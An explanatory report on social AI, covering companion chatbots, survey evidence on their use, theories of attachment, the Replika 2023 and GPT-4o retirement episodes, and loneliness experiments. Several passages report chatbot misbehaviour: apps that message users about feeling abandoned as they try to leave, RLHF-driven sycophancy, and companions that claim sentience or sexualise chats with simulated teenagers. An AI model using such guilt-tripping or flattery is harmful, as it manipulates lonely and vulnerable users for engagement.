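# Social AI: chatbots built for companionship, therapy and comfort, and what research must find out about them

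## What is social AI, and who uses it?

Social AI is conversational artificial intelligence that people use to meet social or emotional needs. It includes chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a fictional character, chatbots that offer something close to therapy, and simulations of people who have died. It also includes some uses of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, such as when people turn to them because they are lonely or want to talk through a quarrel. Estimates of its use range from under 2% of British adults to 72% of American teenagers. Most of the difference comes from disagreement over what counts as social AI, so the estimates mean little without a settled definition.

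### A definition and its edges

The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *All too human?*, defined social AI narrowly, as conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship and romance, and which can typically keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Because the definition depends on a system's purpose, it excludes tutoring and medical chatbots, as well as chatbots that deliver therapy, even if patients become fond of them. Shevlin also excluded ChatGPT, writing not long after its release in November 2022, because OpenAI had neither developed nor marketed it as a friend and its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) was too short to sustain a relationship.

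Shevlin then sorts social AI in two ways. One classification goes by persona, meaning the name, character, backstory and manner that a chatbot keeps up:

- In an *open persona* system the user chooses the personality and the looks, as people do with the companion app Replika.
- A *defined persona* system comes with a fixed character. Microsoft's Xiaoice is one example, and the fictional characters on the platform Character.AI are others.
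- A *real persona* system imitates an actual individual, living or dead. Character.AI's celebrities belong here, and so do griefbots, which imitate a particular dead person.

The other classification is based on how a system reaches its users. Companies develop and market *commercial* social AI, such as Replika. Hobbyists build *community-driven* systems, often on openly released models such as Meta's LLaMA, to cater to niche romantic or other interests; Shevlin names TavernAI and Chub.ai. These have small audiences, but they also get less scrutiny and have fewer safeguards, and some of their users produce illegal content with them. *Indirect* social AI consists of systems that people use for company although their makers intended them for something else. Shevlin's examples include ChatGPT and the therapy chatbot Woebot, which the definition excludes.

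Shevlin has a practical reason for including them after all. People may come to rely on an AI therapist or tutor for companionship, and a law that covers only companion products would miss these cases. But "indirect" describes how a product is used, while "commercial" and "community-driven" describe the products themselves. Once use counts, a product's purpose is no longer enough to decide whether it is social AI. Shevlin's second paper on the subject, *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, moves further toward classifying by use. It divides human-AI relationships into professional, therapeutic, caring, friendly and romantic ones and reserves "social AI" for the last two. It then acknowledges that for a versatile platform such as ChatGPT, it may make more sense to classify each relationship, or even each use, since the same person might write code with it on one occasion and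 chat idly with it on another. By then, ChatGPT could also remember information between conversations, so one of the two original reasons for excluding it no longer applied.

Later usage is mostly broader. The host of the podcast Many Minds (2025), introducing an interview with Shevlin on social AI, listed AI therapists, griefbots and the social uses of ChatGPT and Claude alongside Replika. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses "AI companionship" to cover seeking personal advice, emotional support or role-play from a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, defines "AI companions" as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate role. The two usages are compatible if "social AI" refers to a use and "AI companion" to a product.

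*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate AI companions from other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. JCOTS, which studies technology for the state's legislature, took up the question in August 2026 after legislators sent it two chatbot bills that defined their subject differently. In the commission's view, the emotional risks come from the language model itself and from design features that any chatbot can have, such as flattery, human-like self-presentation and tactics that prolong a conversation. The makers of general-purpose assistants work on personality too. OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and Microsoft's head of AI has described the support he wants a chatbot to give as that of a "companion". Deaths that prompted public concern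 have involved both sorts of product. The way a chatbot is marketed is also a poor guide to how people use it. In a 2025 survey of British 13- to 17-year-olds cited by JCOTS, 79% had used an AI companion, and the preferred "companion" was ChatGPT (78%).

The same report contains the best evidence against its conclusion that the distinction between companions and general-purpose assistants is meaningless for policy. JCOTS describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis and sent their messages to 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose assistants. The assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and the companions 22.2% of the time. Assistants recognised the need for clinical help in 90% of cases, compared with 40% for companions, and gave a specific referral in 73.3%, compared with 11.1%. Companions also more often claim to be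 sentient and engage in sexualised conversation. One exercise with simulated users can't establish how large the difference is in ordinary use, and the products change quickly, but gaps this wide are hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a rule covering only companion products will miss most social use, even though those products seem to carry more risk per conversation.

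### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

The history of social AI starts with ELIZA, a program that had no social purpose in Shevlin's sense. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it between 1964 and 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and turning their words into questions. Although ELIZA had no understanding of what they typed, many of the students who tried it found it easy to talk to, and some told it personal things.

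For decades afterwards, chatbots remained largely a research interest. From 1990 to 2019, judges for the Loebner Prize tried to tell programs from people in typed conversation, and the programs improved slowly and unevenly. Mass-market companion chatbots arrived before modern language models. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic conversation partner, and it has reportedly engaged with more than 660 million people. Replika followed in 2017 and grew out of a chatbot that its founder had made as a memorial to a dead friend. It had over 10 million users by 2023, and its company reported more than 40 million in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Such totals can include everyone who ever signed up, so they are a poor guide to how many people still talk to the product.

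The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, improved the quality of chatbot conversation. It let models track how words relate to each other across long passages, and the models kept improving as developers made them bigger. OpenAI used the design for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It did not tune these models for conversation, but users of the text game AI Dungeon found that clever prompting could produce social exchanges. Engineers who had helped create Google's LaMDA model left to found Character.AI, where users talk to a large cast of characters. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Snapchat and Meta put chatbots inside their social apps.

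Since then, general-purpose assistants have become more like companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. They scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which is anything a model does to build a bond, such as showing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or signalling investment in the user. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, though the trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure because another AI model did the scoring from a rubric. By 2025 an ordinary assistant offered, unasked, much of the warmth and attention that a user in 2023 might have installed a companion app to get.

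### How a companion works

When someone types into a companion app that work went badly, a large language model produces the reply. The model computes which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds a little, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Its fluency comes from training on an enormous quantity of writing from books and websites. After this training alone, the model has no particular character and can continue many kinds of text, including legal contracts and love letters.

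The character comes from written instructions that the app places before the conversation, where the user does not normally see them. They might say that the speaker is called Maya, teases gently, grew up by the sea and has missed the user today. The model then continues the text to fit that description. Users of general-purpose assistants can write such instructions themselves, and some do. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for personal purposes or entertainment, found that 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it, 16% had customised its personality and 16% had assigned it a gender, more often female than male.

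A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so memory takes additional software. The app saves facts or summaries from earlier chats, looks up the ones that seem relevant, and inserts them next to the persona instructions in the text the model is continuing. If the user mentioned a new manager in March, Maya can ask about the manager later, and to the user she seems to have been paying attention. *Ethics at the frontier* lists persistence and personalisation among the features that make it apt to speak of a relationship, and stored memory supplies much of both. It also gives the company a growing file on the user. JCOTS describes systems that log conversations, and sometimes activity in other apps, to adapt tone and content to a person's psychological profile.

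A further round of training partly determines how warm or agreeable a chatbot's replies are. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare sample replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. Developers can also use ratings from users. JCOTS traces sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, to this kind of training. Kirk and colleagues point out that raters judge short, isolated exchanges, whereas users may come back every day for months. A reply that pleases a user in the moment may not serve them well over a year.

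Many products also give the character a visual form. Replika users can design their character's avatar and use their phone's camera to place it in their surroundings. Replika also sends pictures, comments on photos that users upload, and can message users first.

Social AI companies make money by selling subscriptions or extras, or by holding users' attention and selling advertising. Some social media influencers sell subscriptions to chatbots modelled on themselves. JCOTS lists daily login rewards, points and clothes for avatars among the features that keep people engaged, and warns that a company whose revenue depends on engagement may put it ahead of safety. A flat subscription should weaken that incentive, since a customer who talks for ten minutes a week pays the same as one who talks for ten hours and costs less to serve. But it doesn't remove the incentive, because a customer who feels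 attached is presumably less likely to cancel. *Playing Games with My Heart* quotes app store descriptions that offer "support, companionship, solace" and a "romantic partner or mentor".

General-purpose chatbots use almost all of the same technology as companion apps. ChatGPT runs on a language model, stores memories, speaks aloud and was trained using human ratings, and a user can give it a persona in a sentence or two. A companion app differs mainly in its default character, marketing and safeguards. This overlap partly explains why Shevlin and the Virginia commission had so much trouble separating the two. It also affects the count of users, because a survey that asks only about companion apps leaves out most of the people who use AI as a companion.

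### How many people use it

The most informative British figures come from Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed 2,028 adults, chosen to match the census, before a trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose one. Those last two percentages must refer to the social users alone, since 68% is about double the share of adults who reported any social use. On that reading, roughly one in sixty British adults had used an AI designed for companionship during the year.

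The best-known American figure is unusually high. Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions at least once, and that 52% used them a few times a month or more. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that recommends that nobody under 18 use such products. Teenagers take up new technology quickly, but the survey's broad definition also explains much of the result. It described AI companions as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time, and gave chatting about one's day as an example. ChatGPT and Claude counted if respondents used them in that way, so a teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT about their day would be included in the 72%.

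Robb and Mann asked the teenagers what they used companions for, or how they saw them. A third (33%) chose some form of social interaction or relationship. The most common of these answers was conversation practice (18% of all the teenagers), followed by emotional support and role-play (12% each), friendship (9%) and romance or flirtation (8%). Nearly half (46%) regarded the companion as a tool or program.

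A later survey gives another reason to distrust 72% as a measure of AI friendship. In autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers of the same ages told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots at all, fewer than had reported using a *companion* a few months earlier. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so neither is necessarily wrong, but they can't both be taken at face value. Their figures for specific activities are much closer. In Pew's survey, 16% reported using chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, the same 12% that Robb and Mann found for emotional or mental health support.

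A more recent survey of children found still higher rates. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversation or social skills, or roughly a third of all children surveyed for each activity. These figures can't be compared directly with Pew's 12%, because "discussing feelings or personal problems" is a broader category than getting emotional support and the samples cover different ages. Some growth is likely, but its size is unknown.

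Two 2026 surveys of American adults seem to conflict, but arithmetic can resolve the conflict. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS reports that 14% use them for either purpose, but this looks like the sum of the two figures, which double-counts anyone who does both. The true share is between 10% and 14%. In May, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

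The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. They also published the share of these users who had used one for each purpose. Multiplying those shares by 27% makes them comparable to Pew's.

| What counts as use | Share of the "AI companion users" | Approximate share of all adult internet users |
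|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Entertaining oneself | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on one's mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play of situations one might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The Elon survey finds that 10% use chatbots for advice and 5% for company when lonely, within a point or so of Pew's 10% and 4%. So the two surveys cover much the same population, and Elon's headline figure is as high as 27% mainly because it includes entertainment. Whether people regard the chatbot as a friend is a stricter test than any in the table. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users did, or about 8% of adult internet users.

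Survey estimates of how many people use social AI vary widely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites nationally representative American surveys in which 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. That figure is hard to reconcile with the British and American results unless the respondents were unusually heavy users of AI or the question was unusually broad, and it should not be used as an estimate for the general population.

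Companies' own records suggest less social use than surveys do. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", a label that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. A small share like this does not prove that social use is marginal, because log studies count conversations rather than people, as surveys do. If a third of an assistant's users each had one emotional conversation in every twelve, such conversations would make up just under 3% of the total, and both the 33% and the 2.9% would be correct. Log shares also depend heavily on the product. Most conversations on Replika, which people install for company, would presumably count as affective. On ChatGPT, which over 800 million people used each week by late 2025, even a tiny share is a very large number of conversations.

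Use of social AI varies more with age than with sex or education. In the Elon survey, 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 met the broad definition, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 30% for men and 24% for women, and the least and most educated groups differed by only seven percentage points. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) uses a narrower measure and shows a stronger skew toward the young, with a rate among adults under 30 about twice that of adults overall. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from it, which suggests that many people come to social use through ordinary use rather than by looking for an artificial friend.

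People often use AI companions for fun or out of curiosity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes answers from 404 regular users, who gave enjoyment and curiosity as their most common reasons for continuing, ahead of wanting a companion. Among the teenage users in Robb and Mann's study, entertainment was also the most common reason (30%), followed by curiosity (28%).

People who see themselves as having an AI companion are a more committed group, but even they mostly use general-purpose models rather than companion apps. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses survey answers from 467 British and American adults who use text-based AI for social purposes. When asked who their companion was, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 19.7% a dedicated app such as Replika or Kindroid, and 5.4% a chatbot inside a social platform. On average, they had created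 the companion about 19 months earlier and spent five and a half hours a week with it. The standard deviation for weekly hours was 7.5, larger than the average, so a minority of very heavy users probably accounts for much of the total time.

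## Why do people become attached to a chatbot?

People seem to become attached to chatbots through the same habits and needs that bind them to one another. Psychologists disagree about whether the main cause is automatic good manners, the exchange of confidences, or the wish for someone dependable to turn to when upset. All three could operate at once, but they predict different behaviour, especially when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, as Replika did in 2023 and OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026.

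### Manners, confidences and safety

In the 1980s and 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and other researchers found that people apply social rules to computers, such as norms of politeness and gender, without thinking about it. Under this account, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", a user may thank a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. The account predicts that almost anyone will respond socially to a chatbot from the first minute. But *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes recent evidence suggesting that desktop computers, used in many of the classic experiments, have become too mundane to trigger this response. An effect that fades with familiarity can't explain a bond that grows over months. Politeness towards machines in general also doesn't explain why a user wants one particular chatbot.

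Social penetration theory better explains how attachment grows. It holds that people gradually become close by telling each other about themselves, starting with small things and moving on to private ones. Users do tell chatbots things they would not tell another person, but the theory assumes that disclosure is mutual, and a chatbot has only an invented life to disclose. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* draws on a related model, in which telling someone about oneself creates closeness when the reply makes one feel understood, validated and cared for. If this model is right, it matters little whether the chatbot has anything real to disclose.

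Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults, pets and even objects. It holds that stress drives people towards a figure they regard as reliable. It predicts that users will seek out the chatbot when upset, and that they will grieve if it disappears instead of simply picking another. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, searched existing studies for the theory's four markers:

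- *Seeking closeness.* In one study, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, for anything from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked.
- *Separation distress*, meaning sadness and longing when the figure is absent or lost. The evidence here comes mostly from users' reactions to product changes.
- *Safe haven*, meaning a source of comfort in bad moments. Users commonly report such comfort.
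- *Secure base*, meaning a source of enough security to go out and do other things. Students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who did not.

De Freitas calls the evidence for the last marker, a secure base, the most tentative. A secure base would distinguish an attachment from a soothing habit, since people can also crave a television series, miss it when it ends and watch it for comfort. The student study doesn't show that the students' new confidence came from a bond with the chatbot.

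### How the relationship develops

Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users for a study published in 2021, then followed 25 users for 12 weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the relationships in these studies mostly formed gradually, much as social penetration theory describes, but that users differed substantially in how they disclosed and how the relationship went. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) describes three stages that emerged from this work. People first explore out of curiosity and keep the talk superficial. As they come to trust the chatbot, they tell it more and invest emotionally. Later the relationship settles, and they may talk less often although it still matters to them, so hours of use can understate their attachment.

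Based on a literature review, Shu and colleagues hypothesize that a user first expects the AI to be useful, then has good emotional experiences with it, and finally forms a settled view of it as dependable. This would explain why three-quarters of the people with AI companions in the *Self-Expansion Through AI* survey named a general-purpose model, which many of them presumably first opened for a reason other than companionship.

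Hwang and colleagues tested a longer chain of causes in a survey of 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI. Users who credited their companion with more agency (the capacity to think, remember and plan) had a stronger sense of being with a friend. Users with a stronger sense of this engaged more, and those who engaged more reported more attachment and dependence. When the researchers considered all the perceptions together, agency predicted the sense of friendship more consistently than human-likeness did. But the survey measured everything at once, so it can't establish what came first. When the researchers swapped the order of friendship and engagement, about half of the statistical paths were no longer significant, which gives the proposed order only partial support.

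In their second study, 110 of these users were asked to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot, and 84 finished. The chatbot had no name or backstory, only a short instruction to act as a companion and listen. Users saw it differently from their own companion at first, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new one. Users seem to bring much of the relationship with them. However, everyone in the study already had a companion, so it provides little evidence about newcomers, and people who answer the same questionnaire every week may simply drift towards their usual answers.

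Attachment comes partly from the product itself. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, drawing on two weeks of diaries, 75 chat transcripts and an interview with each person. All 24 mentioned convenience, and many valued constant availability; one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". Attachment theory would predict this, since an attachment figure must be available in a crisis to serve as a safe haven. Personalisation also made the chatbot feel familiar, and familiarity built trust. Memory probably has the same effect. When Wu sorted posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, 63% of the posts that cited personalised help or shared history also cited trust or the relationship.

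Chatbots' agreeableness also encourages attachment. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots' language was uniformly positive and persuasive, and concluded that it seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint. Human friendships often lapse when someone moves away or has a child, but a companion chatbot remains just as available after such changes.

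### Comfort and care

De Freitas argues that this combination makes AI companions "hyper attachment objects", able to draw out unusually strong attachment. They appear to lack the shortcomings of other things people become attached to. A childhood blanket is always there but can't answer. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know the fan exists. A dog responds and doesn't judge, but it can't follow a story about a bad day at work. A friend can follow the story but is sometimes busy or disapproving.

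A chatbot can also appear to need comfort. Attachment theorists describe a caregiving system, which moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed, as well as the system that makes them seek protection. A companion app can send a user a message about feeling abandoned, whereas a celebrity does not ask a particular fan for reassurance. Some apps send such messages just as the user tries to leave, so that leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also seeming to desert someone in need.

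De Freitas derives two predictions from this. If experimenters strengthen a user's attachment, for example through personalisation, the chatbot's displays of need should be more effective at keeping that user in the conversation. And if companion chatbots draw people away from human company, feelings of guilt and responsibility towards the AI should explain part of the effect, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. People would then neglect their friends partly because they have directed their care towards the chatbot, and not only because it has satisfied their need for company, as is usually assumed. De Freitas cites no direct test of either prediction.

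The caregiving argument is more original and easier to test. The "hyper" claim rests on counting features, and having more features doesn't make a bond stronger. Earlier findings by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) also limit the claim. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, they asked 101 Replika users from Reddit forums to rate their relationships. The users rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. These users were more attached to their companions than to any other product, but less than to their families and pets.

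### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had been flirting now answered erotic messages with "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why or how long the change would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

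De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share grew by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one over the same weeks of 2022. Posts containing phrases associated with poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software classed as sad, and in 40 of them users linked their sadness to the complete loss of the companion.

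Over the same period, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, five times the number with mental-health language. Some of the uproar was plainly a consumer complaint, although a heartbroken user may also want a refund, and a search for set phrases will miss a good deal of distress. The survey of imagined losses helps to separate distress from consumer complaint. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app or car as to lose Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more.

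The researchers then ran experiments to find out what people were mourning. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejecting scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. An option to restore the old companion lowered the score from 51 to 39. In another experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement. Mourning scores were 14 for users whose companion stayed the same, 21 for those whose companion understood language better, and 40 for those whose companion could now be in love with hundreds of other users at once. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the pattern favours attachment theory over automatic manners, because people minded losing a particular partner and their place in its affections even when the product had improved.

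### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced it and most users lost access. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", but said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

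In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it a "safe haven", a term used in attachment theory. Others objected mainly to having no say, and posts complaining of lost choice were often about users' rights.

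Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort them by content. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal substitute (a post could have two reasons). Trust or the relationship was the most common reason, but only about 15% of all the posts that Wu could interpret cited it.

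*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads (2026)* describes the loss of an AI as abrupt and unannounced, with no possibility of reunion. That fits August 2025 at most partly, since the model soon came back, and it doesn't fit February 2026, when users had two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement, so shock can't have been the main cause of the posts. The campaign also continued after the retirement. In October 2026 supporters were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

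### Do users think someone is there?

Shevlin distinguishes two kinds of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts and feelings to nonhuman things. It is *ironic* when people know they are pretending, as they do with characters in a novel, and *sincere* when they mean it literally, as when a caller mistakes an automated phone service for a person. The difference matters for risk because a user who is convinced that Replika returns their love may be more likely to put it ahead of human friends than one who treats it as a video game.

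Shevlin thinks many users' reports lean towards the sincere kind, and quotes a Replika user who said after the 2023 change that "the person I knew is gone". Shevlin also discusses Blake Lemoine, whom Google dismissed after he claimed its LaMDA model was sentient, and cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed, at least partly, that ChatGPT was conscious.

Lemoine's case is the most convincing of these because he risked his job over the belief. Someone who partly agrees with a questionnaire statement risks nothing, and the language of grief is ambiguous because people also cry over characters they know are invented. *Technically Love (2026)*, a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a Character.AI user who seeks affection from a character but says, "I don't treat the bot as a real person". This is ironic by Shevlin's test. Knowing that a character is make-believe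 evidently doesn't prevent attachment, as Nass and Reeves's work would suggest.

What people do after a loss may reveal more than what they say. Lai recounts that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users described the shutdown as deletion, departure or death. Some thought their companion could be moved and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others thought it was inseparable from the app and mourned an irrevocable death. *When AI Companions Disappear (2026)*, which concerns companion users in China during a change of regulation, cites similar efforts elsewhere to move companions to new platforms, and notes that users doubted whether the same companion had arrived. A person who worries about that is doing more than playing a game, though perhaps not much more than a fan who can't accept a new actor in a familiar part. Shevlin allows that attitudes may form a continuum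 from confident make-believe to full commitment, and the same user may well move along it in one evening.

### From campaigners to ordinary users

Posts about losing a chatbot are a poor measure of how common attachment is, because they come from the people who minded most and are written for an audience. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 over eight months, fewer than one for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's 0.1% figure is a poor measure too. It may amount to several hundred thousand people, but many of them perhaps just liked the way the model wrote. It is also a share of all users, most of whom did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o.

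Comparisons between products suggest that people are usually less attached to assistants than to companion chatbots. De Freitas reports that the Replika researchers compared posts about the 2023 change with posts about GPT-5 and found more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss in the Replika posts. Replika users also ranked their chatbot above a close friend, while ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked theirs below every human relationship. But the Replika users surveyed came from fan forums and felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands, so they may have been unusually solitary to begin with.

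People who say nothing about losing a chatbot may still have been attached to it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* argues that grief for a machine has no social standing, so people who expect ridicule may play it down or hide it. The reactions of Replika and OpenAI users show that some people form strong attachments, even to a general-purpose assistant, and that a company can break them with an update, but they therefore can't show how common such attachments are. Surveys of the general population give a better idea. In the Elon University survey, about 8% of American adult internet users regarded a chatbot as a friend, though this is a much weaker sign of attachment than grief.

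## Do AI companions make people less lonely?

Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards, but most trials that lasted two weeks or more found no reduction in loneliness. In the largest of these trials, which followed more than 12,000 French adults for a month, people who had daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

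### How researchers measure loneliness

Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. A person can therefore feel lonely in a crowded house or live alone without feeling lonely. Researchers have to ask people whether they are lonely, because they can't tell from counting how often someone eats alone.

Many studies use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its short version asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), so totals range from 3 to 9. Researchers disagree about the score at which someone counts as lonely. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025) uses an average above 5, while some other studies require more than 6 or 7.

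The wording of the questions affects what a study can find. One pleasant chat should hardly change someone's answer to "How often do you feel left out?", which is about their life in general. But their agreement with "I feel left out", rated for the present moment, can change in 15 minutes. Psychologists call this momentary feeling "state" loneliness. A chatbot could reduce it every evening and still leave the user as lonely as before by the next afternoon.

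### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence in favour of AI companions comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023 they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot called Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after being told it was a person. Before and after, everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

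| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Reduction in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not statistically significant) |
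| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (loneliness rose) |

The last column divides the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so the chatbot and the human partner both had small effects of almost the same size. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference between the two, and the human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, not a friend. The main analysis excluded about half of the 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension check, but the results held when the researchers included them.

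A week-long experiment in 2024 used a more advanced model that remembered earlier chats. It compared 314 people who talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day with 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell during each day's conversation, on average from 36.6 to 30.7, or 0.20 standard deviations. But it also fell gradually over the week in the group without a chatbot, and the gap between the groups didn't widen. De Freitas has since described the benefit as acute relief that does not accumulate across sessions.

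The researchers think the companion reduced loneliness by making people feel heard, meaning that someone seemed to take in what they said with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they had 1,381 people each use one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that showed no emotion. It didn't fall with a chatbot that would only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. On a 100-point measure of feeling heard, the three chatbots scored 71, 25 and 12. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

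There is evidence that a caring chatbot relieves loneliness better than a cold one, but the evidence for why is weaker. Participants rated the chatbot after talking to it, so people who already felt better may have rated it more highly. The companion also had a human name and chatted more freely, and either could have helped.

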